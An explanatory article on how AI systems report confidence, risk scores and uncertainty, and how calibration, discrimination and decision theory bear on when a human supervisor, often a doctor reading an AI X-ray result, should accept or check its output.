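# Confidence figures, risk scores and human trust in AI outputs

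## Confidence figures, risk scores and uncertainty displays

Many AI systems accompany their output with a signal of how likely it is to be wrong or to lead to harm. Software that reads medical images attaches a percentage to each finding, and a language model can include a confidence level with an answer. The signal is meant for the supervisor, the person who decides whether to accept, check, change or stop what the system proposes. The supervisor may be a doctor, a driver, a caseworker or anyone using a chatbot.

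A confidence figure is the system's reported probability that a particular output is correct. A risk score is a number or level assigned to a bad outcome. An uncertainty display shows the spread of possible answers, for instance as a range, a distribution, a set of candidates or a highlighted passage of text. Developers hope these signals will help people accept correct outputs and catch wrong ones. Whether they do is an empirical question, as is whether presenting the same likelihood as confidence or as risk makes a difference. These terms need some care because the signals are easy to confuse and "risk" covers several different quantities.

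### One X-ray, four signals

Suppose a child comes to an emergency department with a sore wrist after a fall. An AI system reads the X-ray as "no fracture", and the doctor on duty has to decide whether to send the child home. Beside the reading, the screen might show any of the following:

- 92% confidence
- 8% chance of a missed fracture
- medium risk
- 8% chance of a missed fracture, plausible range 2% to 20%

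The first two carry the same information. A reading of "no fracture" is wrong only if there is a fracture, so 92% confidence in it leaves an 8% chance of a missed fracture. If the system had read "fracture" with 92% confidence, the remaining 8% would be the chance of an unnecessary splint.

A label such as "medium risk" replaces a number with a category, and somebody has to choose the cut-offs. *An overview of the performance of AI in fracture detection* describes how BoneView, a fracture-detection product, marks a finding as "Doubt" at 50 to 89% confidence and as "Positive" from 90%. Findings at 51% and 89% therefore look the same on the screen. The percentages express confidence that a fracture is present, so a film with an 8% chance of fracture, according to the software, is reported only as "Negative". The chest X-ray program in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary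 Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* calculates a score from 1 to 100 for each type of finding but gives no access to scores of 50 or below, so a doctor cannot see how low the scores are on a film that appears clear.

The range in the last version describes how well founded the 8% is. A developer who derived the figure from tens of thousands of similar films could give a narrow range, while a few dozen films would justify only a wide one. This differs from the spread of an outcome, as in "the wrist will heal in three to six weeks". A display can include both, and people respond to both. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) reports experiments in which participants saw a forecast's statistical spread and, separately, the forecaster's confidence in it. When the forecast put the chance of the event at 25%, participants were generally more likely to choose the precaution on offer, a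 turn-off, if the forecaster's confidence was low than if it was high. At 50% and 75%, they were less likely to choose it if confidence was low. One plausible reading is that they gave less weight to low-confidence forecasts, whether the stated chance was low or high.

None of the four versions gives the doctor a reason for the doubt. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026), a paper on AI systems that work through many steps, describes this as a structural limit of any single number, because it merges different sources of uncertainty and often cannot identify which remedy is appropriate. On the wrist film, the 8% might come from a blurred image, which calls for a second exposure, or from a growth plate, the band of cartilage near the end of a child's bone. Haupt, Weiß and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*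 that growth plates often mimic fractures. If a growth plate is the cause, the doctor needs a specialist. Highlighting the doubtful spot on the display would help more here than adding a decimal place.

### Three senses of risk

A designer who puts "8% risk" on the screen may mean any of three things.

The simplest risk score is the chance that the output is wrong, or 100% minus the confidence. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), a study of self-driving vehicles and pedestrians, observes that designers often frame uncertainty as the inverse of confidence. Risk in this sense is a property of the output and doesn't measure the consequences of an error.

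Risk can also mean the probability of a bad event in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the oldest of the quantitative senses and gives the example of smokers, whose risk of having their lives shortened by a smoking-related disease is about 50%. For the child with the sore wrist, the bad event might be persistent pain or a temporary loss of hand function, which Haupt and colleagues list among the consequences of a missed fracture. If one missed fracture in ten led to such harm (an invented rate), an 8% chance of a missed fracture would add 0.8 percentage points to the child's risk of that harm. The child would still face some risk even if the reading were certainly right, because sprains can also heal badly.

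A confidence figure can be very high when the risk of an action is also very high. Suppose the software examines an X-ray in which the ends of a broken bone have shifted apart, and classes "send home without treatment" as a high-risk action, with 99% confidence. The 99% is the confidence in that classification, so a supervisor who took it as a go-ahead would approve the action the software had flagged as high-risk.

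Lastly, risk can combine the probability of a harm with its severity. The European Union's AI Act defines the word this way, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A common way to combine the two is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. If an untreated minor wrist fracture counts as 1 on an arbitrary severity scale and an overlooked hip fracture as 20, an 8% chance of the first comes to 0.08 and a 1% chance of the second to 0.2. The hip reading carries the greater risk even though it is much less likely to be wrong. The Act's definition has only the word "combination", which leaves open how much weight severity should get.

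### Scores that rank, labels that hide a number

Some risk scores are rankings rather than probabilities. Transpara, a commercial program that reads mammograms (X-rays of the breast), scores each examination from 1 to 10 by how suspicious it is relative to others. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, roughly 10% of examinations receive each score. An 8 therefore means that about 70% of examinations score lower and about 20% score higher, though a reader could mistake it for an 80% probability, or at least a cause for alarm.

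Norwegian data show how far these scores are from probabilities. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of the program on 117,709 past screening examinations. They knew whether doctors had found cancer at each screening or in the following two years. The newer version gave 13,075 examinations a score of 8, and 27 of these (about 0.2%) were cancer cases. The share was about 6% at a score of 10 and 0.8% across all examinations. An examination with an 8, which the scale classes as "intermediate risk", was thus about a quarter as likely to involve cancer as the average one. The scores also differed between versions. Of the 737 cancers that doctors found at screening, 58 scored 9 or lower with the older version and 10 with the newer one, on the same images.

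Labels raise a similar problem. Another version of Transpara's output sorts examinations into "low", "intermediate" and "elevated", for which the manufacturer expects 0.25, 4 and 167 cancers per 1,000 examinations. "Intermediate" therefore stands for 0.4%, and the 8% in the wrist example would fall between "intermediate" and "elevated". The cancer rate behind a label also varies with the patient's history. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026) followed up 24,427 examinations at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore. Among women with no earlier breast surgery and no biopsy clip (a small metal marker that stays in the tissue), 13.6% of "elevated" examinations involved cancer, compared with 5.5% among women with earlier surgery and 4.9% among those with only a clip. Overall, cancer was about equally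 common in all three groups, at roughly 8 per 1,000, so the difference came from false alarms.

In *Is a score enough?*, Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025) conclude that radiology scores have no inherent meaning, except perhaps at the extremes, and that radiologists will interpret them in their own ways, probably inconsistently. They propose that hospitals show two error rates with each score, calculated from the hospital's own past cases. The false discovery rate is the share of patients at or above the score who do not have the disease, and the false omission rate is the share of patients below it who do. In their example, 98% of mammograms at or above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 show no cancer, while 0.24% of those below 0.2 do. The "8% chance of a missed fracture" would be a false omission rate if the hospital had found a fracture in 8 of every 100 patients whose films the software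 had read as clear. It would then be an average over all such films, not a finding about this particular wrist. Bernstein and colleagues hypothesize that showing the two rates would improve radiologists' decisions, but this has not yet been established.

An output that looks like a probability may not be one. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* gives the example of a program that returns 0.8 for lymphoma in a dog. A vet will readily take this as an 80% chance of lymphoma, but nothing guarantees that 80% of dogs with this score have the disease until someone has compared the program's outputs with known diagnoses and adjusted them.

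### Trust and reliance

Most researchers take their definitions of trust and reliance from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004). It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and reliance as the behaviour of acting on a system's output. Lee and See connect the two using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A doctor may therefore trust X-ray software but have no time to open its report, or distrust it but follow it anyway because there is nobody else to ask at night.

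Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Under-reliance means rejecting correct outputs. Their example is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. In the wrist case, a doctor over-relies by sending a child home with a broken wrist because the software read "no fracture", and under-relies by putting an unbroken wrist in plaster despite a correct reading. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting or checking wrong ones.

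A rise in trust is not by itself a success. Suppose the software is right on 80 of 100 films, and a doctor accepts 70% of its readings but can't tell which are correct. She accepts 56 correct readings and 14 wrong ones. A new display then makes the software look more dependable, so her trust rises and she accepts 90% of its readings, of which 72 are correct and 18 are wrong. Under-reliance has fallen from 24 films to 8, but over-reliance has risen from 14 to 18, and she is no better at picking out the wrong readings. Whether the patients are better off depends on what she would have decided without the software and how much harm each kind of error does.

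People with a more complacent attitude towards automation can still be better at noticing its failures. Lee and See cite an experiment in which, under one of the conditions tested, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%. Someone using a trust questionnaire to predict who would miss more failures would have picked the wrong group.

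Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and they argue that neither trust ratings nor simple agreement with the AI can substitute for it. If a doctor has already concluded that a wrist is sound, her agreement with the software reveals little about reliance. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants therefore decided first, then saw the advice and could revise their decision. Researchers score the results differently. The older approach compares only the advice with the final decision, so a doctor who starts out wrong, receives wrong advice and stays wrong counts as over-reliant. A newer approach, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, excludes this case because the doctor would have been wrong anyway. It counts how often people correct their own mistakes after right advice,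 and how often they keep a right answer despite wrong advice. Two experiments that report "appropriate reliance" may therefore have measured different things. In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, so the results should be applied to doctors or pilots with caution.

### Calibration, discrimination and complementarity

A confidence figure needs both calibration and discrimination to help people rely on the right outputs. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy, so 80% of the outputs marked 80% are correct. Discrimination is the degree to which correct outputs receive higher confidence than wrong ones. A system can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

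Two programs each read 200 films and get 160 right. Program A reports 80% confidence every time, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which films to recheck. A doctor with time to recheck 100 of them would have to choose at random and would find about 20 of the 40 errors. Program B reports 95% confidence on half the films and 65% on the other half, and both figures are accurate. The second half therefore contains 35 of the 40 errors, and a doctor who rechecks that half finds them all. If program B instead showed 99% and 90% for the same two halves, it would overstate its accuracy, but the doctor would still know which half to recheck.

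Researchers measure the two properties separately. For calibration they often use the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort outputs into groups by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (group size ÷ total) × |accuracy − average confidence|

An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 means perfect calibration. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so a value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Programs A and B both have an ECE of 0, but A has an AUROC of 0.5 and B has one of about 0.73. Medical papers often report a different AUROC, which measures how well a score separates patients with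 a disease from patients without it. A high value on that measure does not show that the software can identify its own mistakes.

A model's confidence figures can be too high and also fail to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Haupt and colleagues asked three general-purpose models from 2024 to read 2,298 wrist X-rays of children and give a confidence from 0 to 100 for each. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 90 for 99.4% of the images. Its average confidence was 90.0 both on the images it got right and on those it got wrong, while its accuracy per patient was about 55%. The figure would not have helped a doctor judge which readings to trust, and it would have made the model seem more dependable than it was.

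How well a confidence figure matches actual accuracy also depends on how the developer obtains it. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks it out and places it. The model's internal probabilities for its own actions averaged 0.97, but only 53% of its placements were correct, giving an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.44. When the researchers asked the model separately how likely each candidate piece was, the ECE fell to 0.15, with an AUROC of 0.65, which is modest but better than chance.

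They also tested how people respond to such signals by having 210 participants judge recorded moves. Participants who saw only the AI's default message accepted 78% of its wrong placements and could not tell right placements from wrong ones. When the message described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt on the wrong moves, participants accepted 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the correct ones. However, the researchers placed the doubt using their knowledge of which moves were wrong, which no deployed system can do. When they instead placed it according to the model's own uncertainty, which barely distinguished right moves from wrong ones, the doubt could do more harm than good.

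Lee and See apply the word "calibration" to people too, for the match between someone's trust and what the automation can actually do. They add "temporal specificity", meaning that trust should follow changes in the system's capability from moment to moment. A doctor can adjust her trust this way if the confidence figure varies from film to film with the system's reliability, whereas a constant 80% can at best set her general level of trust.

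Even a well-calibrated, discriminating confidence figure is useful only if the supervisor can do something useful with a doubtful case. To do better together than either does alone, the person and the AI have to err on different cases, a condition called complementarity. If a doctor and the software misread the same 20 films in 100, a warning on exactly those films sends the doctor back to images that she will misread again. If their errors do not overlap, assigning each film to whichever of them reads it correctly would leave no errors. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance* describes complementary errors between chest X-ray software and a single emergency physician. By contrast, in *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures*, a study of hip X-rays that included 197 patients with a fracture, the software missed 2 of the fractures and the radiologists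 missed 15. Together they detected 99.0%, the same share as the software alone.

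## What decision theory says a supervisor can do with each signal

In decision theory, the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. For the doctor with the wrist X-ray, this gives a simple rule for using a confidence figure and shows what the figure leaves out.

### When to accept without checking

Suppose the doctor can either accept the reading "no fracture" or ask a radiologist to look at the film, and suppose for now that the radiologist is always right. Accepting costs nothing if the software is right and causes a loss L if it is wrong. A check costs C either way. If p is the chance of error, she should accept when

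p × L < C, or equivalently p < C ÷ L

If the software's confidence figure is calibrated, 92% confidence means p is 8%. If she assigns a loss of 20 to a check and 1,000 to a missed fracture, in whatever unit she uses, accepting has an expected loss of 80, so she should check. If the loss from a miss is only 100, perhaps because the child has a follow-up appointment in two days, the expected loss is 8 and she should accept. The confidence she should require has dropped from 98% to 80%, so she can't decide from the software's figure alone, which is the same in both cases.

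The rule also leads to the same decision whether the screen shows "92% confidence" or "8% chance of a missed fracture". It assumes that the supervisor uses probabilities as stated, but people tend to distort them, especially small ones.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies the rule to a financial brief. Looking up every line takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours, so a full check saves time on average when the chance of error exceeds 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%. The paper tested this on an AI reviewer that was given both times and the error rate. At an error rate of 5%, the reviewer checked every line in 54% of cases. This inconsistency matters little so close to the threshold, because a full check takes 27 minutes and skipping it wastes an expected 30. A wrong choice wastes more time further from the threshold.

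The cost of a check matters as much as the chance of error. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that this cost may be the real limit on deploying AI in regulated firms. If staff review everything a tool produces, it can still pay for itself when checking is much cheaper than doing the work, as with extracting fields from documents, but not when checking takes almost as long as making the decision.

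Real checks also miss some errors, and one that catches a share r of them is worth its cost when C < r × p × L. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a version of this rule for choosing between weaker and stronger checks, in which the extra cost must be no more than the loss times the chance of an error times the added share caught. Suppose a missed fracture costs 1,000 and the chance of one is 8%. A quick second look that costs 20 and catches 70% of missed fractures reduces the expected loss by 56. A specialist review that costs 60 and catches 95% reduces it by only 20 more but costs 40 more, so the doctor should choose the quick look.

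The checker may fail on the same films as the software. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) defines the benefit of a check as the error rate without it minus the checker's own error rate on those cases. If the radiologist would miss 2 fractures in 100 such films, her reading cuts the errors from 8 to 2. A department that can make only a few checks should therefore use them where they reduce errors most. If she errs on 18% of films at 80% confidence but only 1% of films at 92%, checking the films at 92% prevents more errors.

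Correcting an error also has a cost. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes this cost in its model, in which a worker who detects an AI error has to redo the task. If redoing it costs 100, catching an error saves 900 instead of 1,000, and the threshold rises from 2% to 2.2%.

The doctor can also reject the reading and splint the wrist at once. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), a paper on verifying the reasoning of language models, shows that the choice between accepting, rejecting and using a reliable check depends on two thresholds. Suppose an unnecessary splint costs 50, while a check still costs 20 and a miss 1,000. Sending the child home is best if the chance of a fracture is below 2%, asking the radiologist is best between 2% and 60%, and splinting without a check is best above 60%.

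### What a severity-weighted label hides

A risk score calculated as probability times severity already includes part of this calculation. If the developer assigned the same loss to a missed fracture as the doctor does, the doctor can compare a score of 80 directly with the loss of 20 she assigns to a check.

But a score of 80 can mean an 8% chance of losing 1,000 or an 80% chance of losing 100, and the best action differs. A check costs 20 in either case. In the first case, splinting immediately has a 92% chance of wasting 50, an expected loss of 46, so she should check. In the second, the chance of wasting 50 is 20%, an expected loss of 10, so she should splint without checking.

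A severity-weighted score or label also includes someone else's judgement of the loss. If the developer assumed a loss of 1,000 but this child's follow-up appointment reduces it to 100, the true expected loss is 8% of 100, or 8, and the check isn't worth doing. A doctor who sees the 8% can redo the calculation with her own figure for the loss, which she can't do if she sees only "medium risk".

### What a range adds

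For a single decision with known losses, a range around the 8% does not change the best choice, provided that 8% is the average of the plausible values. Suppose a check carries a loss of 20 and a miss a loss of 200, so that checking is better when p is above 10%. Expected loss rises in proportion to p, so it depends only on the average of p. If that average is 8%, accepting has an expected loss of 16, whether the plausible range is 2% to 20% or 7% to 9%. The developer therefore has to say what the 8% stands for. If it is the most likely value and the average is close to 11%, the midpoint of the wider range, the doctor should check.

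The range becomes useful when she can find out more before deciding. Suppose that two-thirds of films like this one carry a 2% chance of a missed fracture and the rest carry 20%, for an average of 8%, and that a second exposure would show which kind this is. She would accept the first kind, with an expected loss of 4, and check the second, with a loss of 20. Her average loss would fall from 16 to about 9.3, so the exposure is worth up to 6.7. If the range were 7% to 9%, the exposure would be worth nothing, because every value lies below the threshold and she would accept regardless. It would also be worth nothing if the loss from a miss were 1,000, because the threshold would then be 2% and no value in the 2% to 20% range lies below it.

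A hospital can gain more from the same range than a single doctor can. Suppose the software's error rate at this confidence on the hospital's own patients is either 2% or 20%, with the same odds as before, and nobody knows which. Knowing which rate is correct would save about 6,700 over 1,000 films. Checking the first 50 films would cost 1,000 and turn up about one missed fracture if the rate is 2%, or about ten if it is 20%.

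### When calibration is not enough

So far the doctor has had only the software's figure. In practice she has also examined the child and may know things the software doesn't. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that a perfectly calibrated figure can then leave her practically unable to make the best decisions.

Their model has a yes-or-no outcome and a yes-or-no decision, and the right decision is worth more than the wrong one. The decision-maker forms her own estimate, at one of a few levels, before she sees the AI's. She is rational in the sense that a higher estimate from either source never makes her less inclined to act. They show that in infinitely many situations every policy that is rational in this sense is worse than the best possible policy, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the outcome is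 more likely when her own estimate is higher.

The following example uses invented numbers but has the same pattern as the smallest example in their proof. It divides 600 films into six groups of 100, and the table gives the number of fractures in each group.

| Software's chance of a fracture | Doctor's suspicion: low | Doctor's suspicion: medium | Doctor's suspicion: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 10 | 70 |
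| 40% | no films | 70 | 10 |
| 70% | no films | no films | 70 |

The software is calibrated because 90 of the 300 films it rates at 30% show a fracture, as do 80 of the 200 at 40% and 70 of the 100 at 70%. The doctor's suspicion is also informative, with fractures in 10%, 40% and 50% of films as her suspicion rises. If no further check is available, she has to either splint or send the patient home. When a missed fracture is weighted at 100 and an unnecessary splint at 50, splinting is better if the chance of a fracture exceeds 50 ÷ (100 + 50), or one-third.

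The best policy is to splint in the three groups with 70 fractures, for a total loss of 7,500. But this requires a highly suspicious doctor to splint at 30%, send the child home at 40% and splint again at 70%, which no doctor who reads a higher figure as stronger evidence would do. The best policy consistent with the order of the figures is to splint the highly suspicious cases at 40% as well, for a total loss of 11,000. That is still lower than the loss from relying on the software alone (16,500) or the doctor alone (14,500).

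This pattern might arise if most of the films rated 40% that also alarm the doctor show growth plates, which look suspicious to both her and the AI, while at 30% she is suspicious because she pressed on the bone and found it tender. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez describe their own examples as very stylized, but one such reversal is enough for the proof.

Human-alignment rules out reversals. It requires that the chance of a fracture never falls when the software's figure, the doctor's suspicion, or both rise. If it holds, some sensible policy is also the best one. If it holds only approximately, the best sensible policy may lose more than the best policy overall, but the extra loss is limited. With the losses above, and reversals of at most 5 percentage points outside a small share of cases, the extra loss is at most 8.75 per film. That is a weak guarantee, since the best policy in the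 example loses 12.5 per film.

A developer can achieve alignment through multicalibration, which here means calibrating the software separately for each level of the doctor's suspicion. In the example, the software would then show either 10% or 70% for each film, and she could reach the minimum loss by splinting whenever it showed 70%. However, the software needs her level of suspicion as an input before it calculates its figure, and AI systems typically do not have this information.

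The 2023 conditions do not quite cover the choice between accepting and checking, because a check costs 20 whether or not there is an error. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) uses weaker conditions that do cover it. It shows that under perfect alignment, the best policy is a cut-off on the AI's confidence that shifts with the person's own confidence. For example, a doctor might accept "no fracture" when the AI is more than 90% confident if the wrist seems sound to her, but only when it is more than 98% confident if she has doubts.

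Alignment also makes the policy easier to learn. If a doctor has four levels of suspicion and the software can give ten possible figures, she has 40 combinations to learn without alignment, but only four cut-offs with it. The proof assumes that she always finds out whether there was a fracture, but a doctor who sends a child home may never hear that the wrist was broken.

The evidence that alignment helps real people is still limited. In the 2023 paper, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks, such as dating a painting or recognising a city from a photograph. People with AI help did better than people without it on all four, but they outperformed the AI alone only on the city task, where alignment was best. On the painting task, unaided people scored 72.7% on a measure of how well predictions separated the two answers, while assisted people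 scored 82.0% and the AI alone scored 86.7%. The tasks differ in many ways besides alignment, and the researchers advise caution.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) then ran an experiment with 703 participants, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw a perfectly calibrated AI's probability and could change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards participants saw. When participants started with the worse guess, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often.

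Biasing the cards also changed the evidence people had, so this difference is hard to attribute to alignment alone. A cleaner comparison kept the worst-aligned group's distribution of cards and used multicalibration to change only the AI's figures. The largest reversal fell from 20 to 12 percentage points, and participants chose the better colour about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when their first guess had been the better colour and weak otherwise. So far, the measured benefit of realigning an AI's figures is small.

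### Measuring reliance against a rational decision-maker

Decision theory judges each decision by what the supervisor could have known when making it, whereas the usual definition of appropriate reliance judges it by how it turned out. If software has an 80% chance of reading an X-ray correctly and a doctor has only a 20% chance, she decides well by following the software, even if it turns out to be wrong.

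Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build a measure on this idea. They consider cases in which the person's own first judgement and the AI's recommendation differ. The reliance level is the share of these in which the person goes with the AI, and the appropriate level is the share at which a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information would do so. The framework then compares four scores:

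- the baseline, R₀, from always following the AI or always following one's own judgement, whichever is better
- the benchmark, R, from choosing rationally case by case
- the constrained benchmark, Rₘ, from choosing as well as possible while following the AI exactly as often as the real person did
- the real person's score, B

R − R₀ is the most that combining the two judgements could gain, and the framework expresses both kinds of loss as a share of it:

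reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. (This is the person's discrimination between good and bad advice, as distinct from that of the confidence figure.)

Suppose a doctor and the software disagree on 100 films. On the 60 clear films, the software is right 80% of the time and the doctor 20%. On the 40 films with prominent growth plates, the software is right 25% of the time and the doctor 75%. Always following the software gives 58 correct decisions, which is the baseline. Following the software on the clear films and the doctor on the rest gives 78, which is the benchmark and 20 more than the baseline.

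The doctor follows the software on 50 clear films and 20 with growth plates, a total of 70 instead of the ideal 60, and gets 62 decisions right. The best possible result with 70 is 73, so her reliance loss is 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. She loses another 11 correct decisions by following the software on the wrong films, a discrimination loss of 11 ÷ 20, or 55%. Telling her that she trusts the software too much would address only the reliance loss, which is the smaller of the two.

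Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which participants answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations led people to over-rely on the AI. Guo's team confirmed that participants followed the AI too often, but this caused very little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Participants with AI help did better than either the AI or people alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain.

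In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than they were that even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their input. Relying on the AI better could at most have brought participants close to its own score, whatever the display showed.

A statement of the software's overall accuracy may reduce reliance loss, and a confidence figure that varies from case to case may reduce discrimination loss. But Guo and colleagues expect that measures against one loss will usually affect the other. In the hotel experiment, participants who saw the AI's overall accuracy had a lower discrimination loss than those who saw its reasons highlighted in the text, with about the same reliance loss. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) also cites earlier work in which showing confidence brought people's trust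 closer to the model's performance but did not by itself improve joint decisions.

The framework requires researchers to know what people would have decided alone, and it does not fit cases where the answer is a quantity and people can choose a value between their own and the AI's. The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every case is unique, as with text documents, because calculating it from the observed outcomes assumes the rational decision-maker knew those outcomes in advance.

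### If the supervisor does not know her losses

A doctor can apply the acceptance rule without putting a number on the harm of a missed fracture, which few doctors could do. She only has to know whether the ratio of that harm to the burden of a check is above or below the threshold. At an 8% chance of error, she should check if a miss is more than 12.5 times as bad as a check, so she can decide to check without knowing whether the ratio is 30 or 300. Her uncertainty becomes a problem when it spans the threshold, for instance if the ratio could be anywhere from 5 to 50.

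A developer can also improve a signal without knowing anyone's losses. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) draws on a 1951 result by the statistician David Blackwell. If two signals are calibrated and one spreads out the other's probabilities while keeping their average, the more spread-out signal is at least as good for every decision-maker. For example, a developer could split a constant 8% into accurate figures of 2% and 20%. Many pairs of signals can't be ranked this way because one is better at identifying the safest cases and the other the most dangerous, so the choice between them depends on the losses.

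Blackwell's result applies to someone who uses the signal well to make the decision at hand, but not to learning. In the paper's experiment, 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer, practised with a 94% accurate AI and then worked without it. Only those who had seen overcautious probabilities, rather than well-calibrated ones, became better calibrated themselves.

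A harder problem is deciding whose losses should count. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* gives the worker and the institution separate payoffs, so they can prefer different decisions about the same film. If the hospital and its patient lose 1,000 from a miss but the doctor feels only a tenth of that, then at an 8% chance of a miss, their expected loss from accepting the AI's reading is 80 and hers is 8. If checking takes time she values at 20, she accepts the reading when they would want her to check it, and a more accurate confidence figure would not settle this disagreement.

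Every score in Guo and colleagues' framework also requires a payoff rule. Researchers can set one by paying participants, say, 50 cents for each correct decision, which makes a miss and a false alarm equally bad. The level of reliance that is appropriate in such an experiment may therefore be wrong in a hospital where a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

Severity-weighted labels are also open to the objection, because their developers had to choose a loss too. The developers may have chosen better than the user could, since a parent with a symptom-checking app probably doesn't know how serious an untreated wrist fracture is. Showing the probability and the severity separately would tell the parent this and still let them consider facts the developer couldn't foresee, such as the appointment in two days.

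## Whether the numbers AI systems report match their accuracy

Outputs marked 92% are often not right 92% of the time, although the rules in the previous section assume they are. The gap between the figure and the actual accuracy depends on how the developer obtains the figure and how hard the task is.

### Four ways to produce a confidence figure

Software that sorts images into categories computes a raw score for each category and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. With two categories, only the difference d between the raw scores matters:

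probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

If X-ray software gives "no fracture" a raw score 2.94 higher than "fracture", it reports 95% confidence in "no fracture". Neural networks are often overconfident, so developers rescale the scores. They take X-rays with known diagnoses that they did not use in training, then divide all the raw scores by a number T (the "temperature"), chosen so that the resulting probabilities best fit those diagnoses. If T is 2, the difference of 2.94 becomes 1.47 and the 95% becomes 81%. Rescaling keeps the X-rays in the same order of confidence, so a doctor with time to recheck 20 of them would pick the same 20. It works only while new X-rays resemble the ones used to choose T. If someone uploads an ankle X-ray by mistake, the software still divides 100% between "fracture" and "no fracture".

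A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. When the model answers in its own words, token probabilities measure its confidence in a particular wording. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the capital of France, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same but each receive part of the probability. Token probabilities can also be uninformative when a model reasons in writing before it answers. The model has usually settled on an answer by the time it states one, so the answer's tokens receive probabilities close to 100%. Many commercial providers don't disclose token probabilities.

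Developers can avoid the wording problem by asking the same question several times and grouping the replies by meaning. If seven of ten replies mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues found this figure well calibrated in base models, which have only learned to predict text, as long as they answered in a word or a sentence. Their explanation is that training tends to remove mismatches between agreement and accuracy. If a model's replies agree 70% of the time on questions where it is right 60% of the time, it would predict its training text better by moving some probability to other answers. This requires the model to predict how likely each answer is before it writes anything. Written-out reasoning makes that harder, and calibration did become unreliable when the models reasoned step by step. The method also requires several runs per question, and a model that gives the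 same wrong answer every time gets a confidence of 100%.

The simplest method is to ask the model for a number, known as verbalised confidence. This works with any language model, but the number is generated text and depends on how the question is asked. Scale AI, a company that tests models, found that a different prompt changed the calibration of OpenAI's o3 on a set of maths problems. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) describes an experiment in which six models saw the same answers, presented either as the model's own earlier reply or as a suggestion from the user. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, depending on how the researchers elicited it. Developers can therefore reduce overconfidence without retraining by presenting the model's answer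 as the user's.

### Calculating the gap

The expected calibration error (ECE) from the first section is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups, or bins, weighted by the size of each bin. Suppose a program reads 200 films with the following results.

| Confidence | Films | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 0.15 |
| 75% | 60 | 36 | 60% | 0.15 |
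| 55% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 0.05 |

ECE = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.13

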